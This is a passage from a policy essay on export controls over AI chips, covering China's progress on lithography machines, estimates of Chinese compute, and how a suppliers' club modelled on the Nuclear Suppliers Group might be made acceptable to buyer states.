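The EUV effort is at an earlier stage. In *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Jacobs relays a Reuters investigation of a prototype in Shenzhen that fills almost a whole factory floor. Engineers, including some formerly at ASML, completed it in early 2025, partly with components from old ASML machines. It produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

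In autumn 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source with an output of more than 15 watts. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The 15-watt figure may overstate the usable output, because the company seems to measure the light where it is created, before the machine's mirrors collect it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's supplier had reached 11 watts, measured after collection, by 2012, and ASML's machines went into volume production with 250-watt sources in 2018. At the same pace, a Chinese source might be ready around 2032, but the mirrors, the moving stage for the wafer and the light-sensitive chemicals would have to be ready too.

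| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | – | Working chips in 2028 |
| People close to the Shenzhen project | – | Working chips in 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis (March 2026) | Entirely Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS, a Swiss bank (September 2026) | Volume production in 2028–31 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project (June 2026) | Commercial 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s | Commercial production in the late 2030s |

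These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because they predict different milestones. UBS's figures, from TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), are for the manufacture of the machines. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates when factories will use them to make advanced chips in bulk. These milestones can be years apart. ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006, but commercial production with them began only in 2019.

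The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its dates on ASML's history. It judges the Shenzhen prototype roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. TSMC began commercial 5-nanometre production with EUV in 2020, 14 or 12 years later. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2039 or 2037.

One company's history is a weak basis for a forecast, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approach worked, it has hired people who took part, and its state will pay without expecting a profit. But ASML could rely on the world's best suppliers of optics and lasers, and on leading-edge customers who helped fix its machines. The AI Futures Project doubted that Chinese chipmakers would want to test inferior domestic machines. The deliveries to factories a month later weaken that reason for expecting slow progress, but they give little reason to change the forecast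 date for EUV. Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean specialist in EUV, told The Korea Herald that volume production within a decade is unlikely and that brute force will not achieve it.

Chinese firms have advanced faster with other chipmaking tools, and the government has given them a guaranteed market. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. The rule is unpublished, and officials relax it for advanced production lines where no adequate Chinese tool exists. The investment bank Bernstein expects domestic suppliers' share of the Chinese market for these tools to rise from 28% in 2026 to 52% in 2028, according to *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* on the Vietnamese site Soha.

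Foreign sales may fall only slightly even as the foreign share shrinks, because the market is growing. TrendForce reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese spending on this equipment will grow from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028. If both banks are right and are describing the same market, Chinese firms' imports will fall only from about $32 billion to $29 billion. The remaining imports will include the tools that are hardest to replace.

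### Programmes outside China

Most other governments with chip programmes are building plants that use the same machines. The European Union wants a fifth of world chip production by 2030, but its auditors said in 2025 that it would probably fall far short. TSMC's joint plant in Dresden will make older generations of chips, mainly for cars and industry. Tata and a Taiwanese firm also plan to make older generations at India's first large chip factory.

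Japan's plans are unusually ambitious. The state-backed company Rapidus aims to make 2-nanometre chips from 2027, which would create a source of advanced processors outside Taiwan. But it relies on ASML's EUV machines and on technology from IBM. Japan is already a supplier state, so success would give it more influence over the American-led controls without putting any production beyond the suppliers' reach.

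The Gulf states are buying finished chips. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips the US government planned to let the United Arab Emirates buy in 2025 equal half of Huawei's total production in China that year. This makes the Emirates an important host of AI computing, but the US government can still refuse further shipments.

Few buyers can buy from Huawei instead. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company has no plans for large-scale exports because it cannot meet demand in China, according to *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* on the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức. Huawei may export limited quantities to a few countries with urgent needs.

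### Doing more with the same chips

Suppliers can also lose control as algorithms improve, even if nobody makes another chip. Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, nearly a threefold reduction each year. Barnett collected estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. These estimates probably differ partly in whether they count gains from better training data and from techniques applied after the main training run.

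Suppose an outsider can put 4% as much compute into a training run as the leading developer does today, and never gets any more. It needs methods that are 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 times as efficient to match today's leading model. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it gets there after t years, where

g^t = 25, so t = ln 25 ÷ ln g.

Both sides' compute is growing. According to McGuire, the compute used in the largest training runs has multiplied by an average of 4.2 each year since 2018. If the outsider's compute grows at the same rate and stays at 4% of the leader's, the outsider reaches today's leading level after ln 25 ÷ ln (4.2 × g) years.

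| Yearly gain in efficiency | Outsider's compute stays constant | Outsider's compute grows 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| 60 times | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |

By then the leader will have more capable models. But if a danger begins at a fixed level of capability that today's best model has already reached, suppliers who limited everyone else to 4% of that model's compute would delay them from reaching that level by three years at most.

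The formula assumes that the outsider learns every new method immediately and benefits from it as much as the leader does, but both assumptions are doubtful. Leading American companies no longer publish their best methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured progress came from changes that help large training runs more than small ones, especially the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If either assumption is wrong, an outsider with little compute would catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

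Developers are also learning to train one model at many sites. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually share a building. A method that Google DeepMind published in 2023 lets groups of chips work independently for hundreds of steps before they combine their results. In a test with eight groups, it performed as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

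The American company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train a model on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion pieces of text. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece:

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations.

A frontier training run is more than a thousand times larger, and nobody has publicly shown that the method works as well at that size. Spreading out the training lets a developer combine chips from several sites, each of which may be too small to attract attention or exceed a legal limit, but it adds no compute. It therefore weakens a supplier's ability to observe computing more than its ability to refuse to supply chips. It could be especially useful in China, where chips have arrived through many channels and in batches of different sizes.

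### Why Chinese models trail by only months

Chinese AI models are about 6.5 months behind American ones, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose study is covered in ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That gap seems strangely small if Chinese chips are years behind.

Chinese developers have mostly used other countries' chips. Epoch AI looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

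The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies now have access to the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, including domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and about 1 million H100-equivalents rented abroad. The institute expects the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, of which 2.8 million would be rented. About 65% of the 2027 total would be American designs.

All such totals are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggled compute alone at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, and its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute China had. But by all these estimates, Chinese developers have far more compute than Huawei could have supplied.

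The comparison between months and years is also misleading, because it sets the age of a chip against the age of a model. A company can make up for old chips by using more of them. What matters for training is the total, and here the Institute for Progress gives the United States a 16-fold advantage. The formula above, with 16 in place of 25 and compute growing 4.2 times a year on both sides, turns this into a lag of

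ln 16 ÷ ln (4.2 × 3) ≈ 1.1 years

if efficiency triples each year, and about six months if it improves 60-fold. So a large gap in compute should produce a lag of only six to thirteen months, because the whole field moves so fast. The reported lag is near the bottom of that range. To get it from compute alone, efficiency would have to improve about 40-fold a year.

More probably, Chinese developers have had other help. The Institute for Progress stresses distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this aggressively with American models, and Beijing rejects the charge. Distillation lets a developer follow a leader with fewer resources, but it may not help anyone overtake one. A company can also put a larger share of its chips into a single training run, which leaves fewer to serve customers or try out new ideas, a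 shortage that a lag in test scores would not reveal.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how far the suppliers could set Chinese developers back by taking foreign compute away. The forecast for 2027 predates the November rule on remote access. If that rule removed all 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents, Chinese developers would lose about a third of their expected compute and fall roughly two months further behind, assuming efficiency triples each year. If they lost all American-designed chips, at home and abroad, they would fall about five months further behind.

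These are probably underestimates, since the formula treats Huawei's chips as equal to Nvidia's at the same rated speed, and DeepSeek's experience suggests they are not. The effect would also grow, because Huawei's output using Chinese memory barely reaches 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Without imports, China's compute would increase slowly while American compute kept multiplying. If Chinese compute did not grow for a year and American compute grew 4.2 times, a 16-fold gap would become 67-fold. Imported and rented chips have so far prevented this.

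### Forecasts to check

| Forecast | Date | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Aishengna makes about 20 immersion DUV machines | End of 2027 | Chipmakers order more after testing the first ones |
| Shenzhen prototype makes working chips | 2028 (official) or 2030 (insiders) | Outside laboratories examine a chip and find patterns that EUV printed |
| Chinese firms supply 52% of the country's chipmaking tools | End of 2028 | Foreign toolmakers report lower sales in China |
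| Huawei makes around 1% of Nvidia's compute on Chinese HBM | Through 2028 | CXMT uses no more than about 100,000 wafers a month for HBM |
| Huawei launches its first stacked Ascend | 2030 | Customers receive it in large numbers |
| Factories use Chinese EUV machines commercially | Late 2030s | A Chinese chipmaker sells 5-nanometre chips in bulk without ASML's machines |

Announcements are poor evidence for any of these. Ahn told The Korea Herald, according to The Tribune, that a Chinese-made DUV machine had caused a stir a few years ago, but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Taking chips apart provides more reliable evidence. When analysts did this with an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. If analysts take apart an Ascend 960 in 2027 and find only Chinese parts, and Huawei is selling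 millions of these chips, Epoch AI's forecast is too low.

The lag of Chinese models will be harder to interpret. If the November rule is effective, they should fall further behind during 2027, but only by a month or two at first, which is within the error of most comparisons. Better distillation could hide the effect completely. The effect would probably appear sooner in delays to large training runs and higher prices for computing time inside China.

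## Could oversight by suppliers be made acceptable to others?

If the supplier states keep most of their hold over AI chips into the 2030s, they will have several years to offer terms that other countries might accept. Their closest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on the conditions they attach to nuclear exports. Governments have argued about the group for half a century, over many of the issues that now divide chip suppliers and buyers.

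### A club of nuclear exporters

In the 1950s and 1960s a government that wanted nuclear technology could play suppliers off against each other. India did this especially well, according to Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). The head of its nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow in 1955 just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then told the Americans what the Soviet Union could offer, and got better technology, financing and terms of use from Washington. American companies later helped India set up its first plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and in May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device.

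In response, seven exporters met in London in 1975: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They published guidelines in 1978 but did little more together until the early 1990s, when they learned that Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), had been buying uncontrolled dual-use goods for a secret weapons programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), its own account of its work, sets out the rules that members adopted in 1992. Members export reactors, fuel and other specialised items to a state without nuclear weapons only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect all its nuclear activities. When one member refuses to sell a dual-use item, the others consult it before approving such a sale. Suppliers of chipmaking tools have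 no rule requiring them to consult each other in this way.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members and decides by consensus. It has no secretariat or general budget. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences. According to the group, members have refused exports to only a few parties to the NPT, and almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside IAEA inspection.

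A suppliers' club can include many buyers. Most members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group are major importers of nuclear goods, and they must give suppliers the same assurances as outsiders do. But the group expects new members to be able to supply controlled items, or at least handle them in transit, and many developing countries do neither.

### The complaint from outside

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy without discrimination, and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Many developing countries regard this as what they were promised in return for giving up nuclear weapons. At the treaty's review conference in May 2026, the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) complained of undue restrictions on exports to developing countries, including through "non inclusive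 and targeted export control regimes". It also claimed a sovereign right to the full fuel cycle, which includes the enrichment technology that suppliers are most reluctant to sell.

The Non-Aligned Movement's *Safeguards* (2025) asked the nuclear-weapon states to accept full inspection too. It also called on suppliers not to restrict any party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that already accepts such inspection.

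The group replies that confidential meetings make consensus easier and that it publishes its decisions. It says it understands why outsiders object to requirements adopted without them. A state can declare that it will follow the guidelines, but this gives it no rights in the group.

The outsiders have a point, because a state can meet every published condition and still be refused what it wants to buy. Since 1994 the guidelines have called for members to refuse an export unless they are satisfied that it is safe, even when the buyer is a party to the NPT. Iraq's deception was a good reason for this rule, but the rule leaves the final judgement with the seller, so accepting inspection does not guarantee a state access.

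### An exception for India

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members supply India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. The United States had promised India civilian nuclear cooperation in 2005. In return, India separated its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA inspection and continued its moratorium on nuclear tests.

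The exemption brought more of India's reactors under inspection, but it also gave India much of the trade that other states had got by renouncing nuclear weapons. India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, yet the Movement's NPT members still object to nuclear supplies for states outside the treaty. A chip regime would invite the same resentment if it demanded safety rules from most buyers and waived them for a strategic partner.

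India and Pakistan have since sought full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, says that both have failed because they are not parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. GKToday's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, an Indian reference page, names China as the main opponent. In June 2026 India was still collecting promises of support, most recently from Slovakia, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

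The Nuclear Suppliers Group's criteria do not settle whether India can join, because they list NPT membership only as a factor that governments should consider. The group admits members by consensus, so any one member can keep India out. If a chip club admitted buyers the same way, any member, including the United States, could exclude a country it disliked.

### Whether the group slowed proliferation

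Ten states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2014. Seven did so by 1974, before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed, or about one every four years. Two did so from 1975 to 1990, or one every eight years, and one did so later. Gheorghe credits the group with this slowdown, calls it a highly effective cartel, and argues that better relations between the superpowers made the group possible.

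The dates support this explanation less than they first seem to. Five of the first seven nuclear states had tested a weapon by 1964, and Israel had probably assembled one by 1967. From 1968, when the NPT opened for signature, to 1974, only India joined them. One new nuclear power in seven years is almost the same rate as two in the sixteen years that followed. In a review of Gheorghe's article, Early (2020) thinks the treaty and the wider rules and norms around it could explain the decline. He adds that suppliers had learned from India's test which technology was dangerous to share.

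Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants are better evidence of the group's influence, because it controls these most tightly. These sales fell sharply after 1975, and the few that went ahead came with strict inspection.

States could also build such plants instead of buying them. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied 21 programmes for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and concluded that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says most countries able to make nuclear weapons have chosen not to, and he thinks their economic and security ties with other states best explain this.

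The Nuclear Suppliers Group probably blocked the easiest way to get a bomb, but other countries' restraint also owed much to treaties, alliances and norms. Controls on chipmaking might last longer, since an EUV machine is far harder to copy than a centrifuge. Even so, the nuclear record gives little reason to think that suppliers could keep buyers compliant for decades through export controls alone.

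### Where chips differ

The Nuclear Suppliers Group can ask buyers to accept IAEA inspection because the agency already exists and nearly every state has joined the NPT. A group of chip suppliers would have neither a treaty nor inspectors. It would have to write the safety standard, judge who met it and punish those who didn't, and buyers would have good reason to distrust a seller that did all three.

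Civilian demand for AI chips is also much larger than for uranium enrichment, and harder to separate from dangerous use. Few countries need an enrichment plant, but almost every country has companies that want AI chips. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to about 5%, as in most power reactors, or to around 90%, as in weapons, but a chip used to analyse tumour scans can be physically identical to one used to train a dangerous system.

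The nuclear group also included both Cold War rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, from the start. Each wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and each had nuclear technology to sell. The chip suppliers have cooperated mainly to restrict China. By Gheorghe's reasoning, suppliers cooperate less well when great powers are intense rivals, so a group of chip suppliers that left China out would face worse conditions for cooperation than the nuclear group did.

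### What suppliers could change

Each of the following changes would answer a complaint that buyers have about American chip rules or that non-aligned states have about nuclear ones.

| Change | Complaint it answers | Cost to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Buyers cannot tell what would earn them a licence | Less freedom to favour friends |
| Reasons and appeal | Security may be a cover for commercial rivalry | Delay, and a risk of exposing intelligence |
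| Seats for buyer states | Those who must obey have no say | Slower decisions and some blocked restrictions |
| Independent inspectorate | A commercial and military rival judges the facts | Money, and foreign inspectors in suppliers' own data centres |
| Equal rules for suppliers' developers | The overseer exempts itself | American companies lose some speed and secrecy |
| Guaranteed access for compliant states | Obeying the rules does not secure supply | Less leverage, and fewer chips for domestic customers during shortages |
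| Expiry dates | Emergency controls become permanent | A new political fight at each renewal |

An appeal is possible even when the evidence is secret. In 2009 the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson to hear requests from people and companies to be removed from its al-Qaeda sanctions list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Council. A similar procedure could let a Brazilian company challenge the refusal of a chip licence. The reviewer would need access to the intelligence behind the refusal, which the US government would probably resist giving.

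If buyers have seats on the oversight body, it needs a voting rule other than consensus, which would let one importer block any decision. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave exporting countries 1,000 votes in total and importing countries another 1,000, and most decisions needed a majority on each side. Under such a rule, chip buyers could block a new restriction but could not force anyone to sell. Suppliers would also want to act at once in an emergency, so they could be allowed to suspend shipments for 90 days, with any extension needing the votes of both sides. A suspension would do limited harm to an innocent buyer, because its existing chips would keep running.

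An independent inspectorate would need to protect what it learns. The Non-Aligned Movement complains of past leaks of confidential information about nuclear sites, and data centres contain trade secrets that competitors would pay for. The inspectorate would be easier to accept if the same rules applied to supplier states, because Google and OpenAI would then have as much to lose from a leak as anyone. However, those rules would burden the United States more than any other supplier.

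Suppliers would give up less by accepting expiry dates. The House version of the MATCH Act already includes one, set at five years. But an expiry date helps buyers only if it applies to the restrictions. A promise of access that also ended after five years would leave a company unsure whether to build a data centre that takes several years to pay for itself.

The right to buy chips does little for a country that can't afford them. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace therefore offers a share of AI's benefits, and Belfield wants his international agency to promote access as well as safety. He cites proposals from a French government commission for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. If suppliers set aside 1% of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026, poorer states would get 59,000, which would cost about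 $1.8 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. Large American companies spend far more than that on data centres, though the recipients would also need electricity and engineers. A fixed levy on chip exports would provide money more reliably than donations. The Non-Aligned Movement says that some of the IAEA's technical cooperation projects remain unfunded, and asks for predictable financing.

### Whether guaranteed access discourages domestic chips

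The case for a guarantee is that buyers develop substitutes partly because they fear being cut off. In the invented example of the Chinese cloud company, domestic chips cost D = $30 million more than American ones, and losing American supply halfway through would cost L = $200 million. If the company sees a chance r = 25% of losing supply without any promise, its expected loss from buying American is $50 million. That is more than the extra $30 million for domestic chips, so it buys domestic.

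Now suppose the supplier guarantees access, and the company thinks the guarantee will hold with probability q. It faces the old risk only if the guarantee fails, so it will buy American chips if

(1 − q) × r × L < D, which means q > 1 − D ÷ (r × L).

With these figures, q must exceed 40%, so the company need not trust the supplier very much. But if domestic chips improve until they cost only $10 million more, q must exceed 80%, and once they cost the same, no promise is enough. A guarantee is therefore most useful early, while the alternatives are still poor.

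Governments have other reasons to support domestic chip production, such as jobs, prestige and military supply, and a guaranteed supply of chips for civilian use would not address these. Nuclear fuel is a rough comparison. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to give up enrichment and reprocessing, and it then bought reactors from South Korea. Since 2019 the IAEA has also kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for states that lose their supply. But the non-aligned states still urge caution about fuel guarantees and insist on their right to enrich. A guarantee can satisfy a government that mainly wants electricity, but is less useful to one that wants independence.

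By this reasoning, guaranteed access should reduce the incentive to build domestic chips in countries like Brazil and Malaysia. The effect should be much smaller in China, where Beijing promotes domestic chips even when American ones are on sale. Nobody has tested either prediction, because no supplier state has yet given a binding guarantee of access.

### Why buyers might not believe the promise

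The United States has broken a similar promise before. In 1963 it agreed to supply fuel for 30 years to the Tarapur nuclear power station in India, which American companies built. In 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear device, Congress passed a law that barred nuclear exports, even under existing agreements, unless the buyer opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, American deliveries ended, and France took over the supply in the 1980s. The new condition was reasonable after the test, but India had committed to the power station on the old terms.

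American chip policy has changed faster. The next administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, so a promise made by one president would persuade few buyers. A promise written into a treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to reverse, though a later Congress could still change the law, as it did in the Tarapur case.

Supply guarantees from the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would be credible only if the United States agreed not to use its foreign direct product rule against compliant buyers. Without that agreement, Washington could still block the chips even if all three states had guaranteed them.

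India's nuclear agreement with the United States supported a reserve of fuel in case supplies stopped. A reserve of chips would be a weaker safeguard because chips soon become outdated. Suppliers could instead deliver large orders early and leave out any means of switching the chips off remotely. They could also pay into a fund that would compensate a buyer cut off without cause.

Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control, in which several parties would have to approve a risky training run. The same principle could protect buyers by preventing any single state from cutting one of them off.

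Each of these measures makes the promise more believable by taking some power from the supplier, but the supplier may need that power if a buyer trains a dangerous system. The guarantee should therefore have one exception. Supply would stop if the inspectorate found a serious breach and the members confirmed it by vote.

### Four arrangements compared

The third arrangement in this table is a suppliers' club with all seven changes above. Like the treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose, the broad treaty would include China, but it would not necessarily halt AI development. The scores are judgements.

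| | Unilateral licensing | Suppliers' club | Club with buyer seats and guaranteed access | Broad treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice for buyers | Very low: they can comment on rules | Low: only suppliers vote | Medium to high: buyers can block restrictions | High on joining; lower later if great powers hold vetoes |
| Reciprocity | Low: export rules exempt American developers | Low unless members also regulate themselves | High if inspectors visit suppliers too | High, except perhaps for military sites |
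| Speed | High: weeks or months | Medium: months or years | Low to medium: several years | Low: perhaps decades |
| Enforcement | Strong refusal of chips, weak refusal of tools, poor view of use | Strong refusal of both, poor view of use | Good view of members' use, slower penalties | Best view of use, weak penalties for great powers |
| Incentive to build domestic chips | High: terms can change overnight | High for China, somewhat lower for others | Low for most buyers, still high for China | Low while states trust the treaty |

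The estimates of speed draw partly on nuclear history. Nuclear suppliers took three years from their first meeting to publish guidelines and another fourteen to require full inspection, even though they had a treaty and an inspectorate from the start. A chip suppliers' club that gave buyers seats would first have to create its inspectorate.

A plain suppliers' club would be somewhat more predictable than unilateral licensing, because several governments would have to agree before the terms changed. That would reassure Brazil more than China. If all the suppliers refused to sell China the same tools, China could no longer switch suppliers and would have more reason to make its own.

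Supplier states would lose some speed and some freedom to punish if they gave buyers seats on the oversight body and guaranteed them access to chips. In return, buyers would let inspectors see how they use their chips, which export licences have never achieved. This looks like the best deal most buyer states could get within a few years, provided that the United States accepts the same inspection.

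China could take a buyer's seat in such a club only if the United States allowed it. Belfield expects an international agency to consist of American allies and exclude China, because the United States and China are generally hostile to each other, China objects to export controls, and Western countries fear espionage. The agency's inspectors would then have no access to Chinese data centres.
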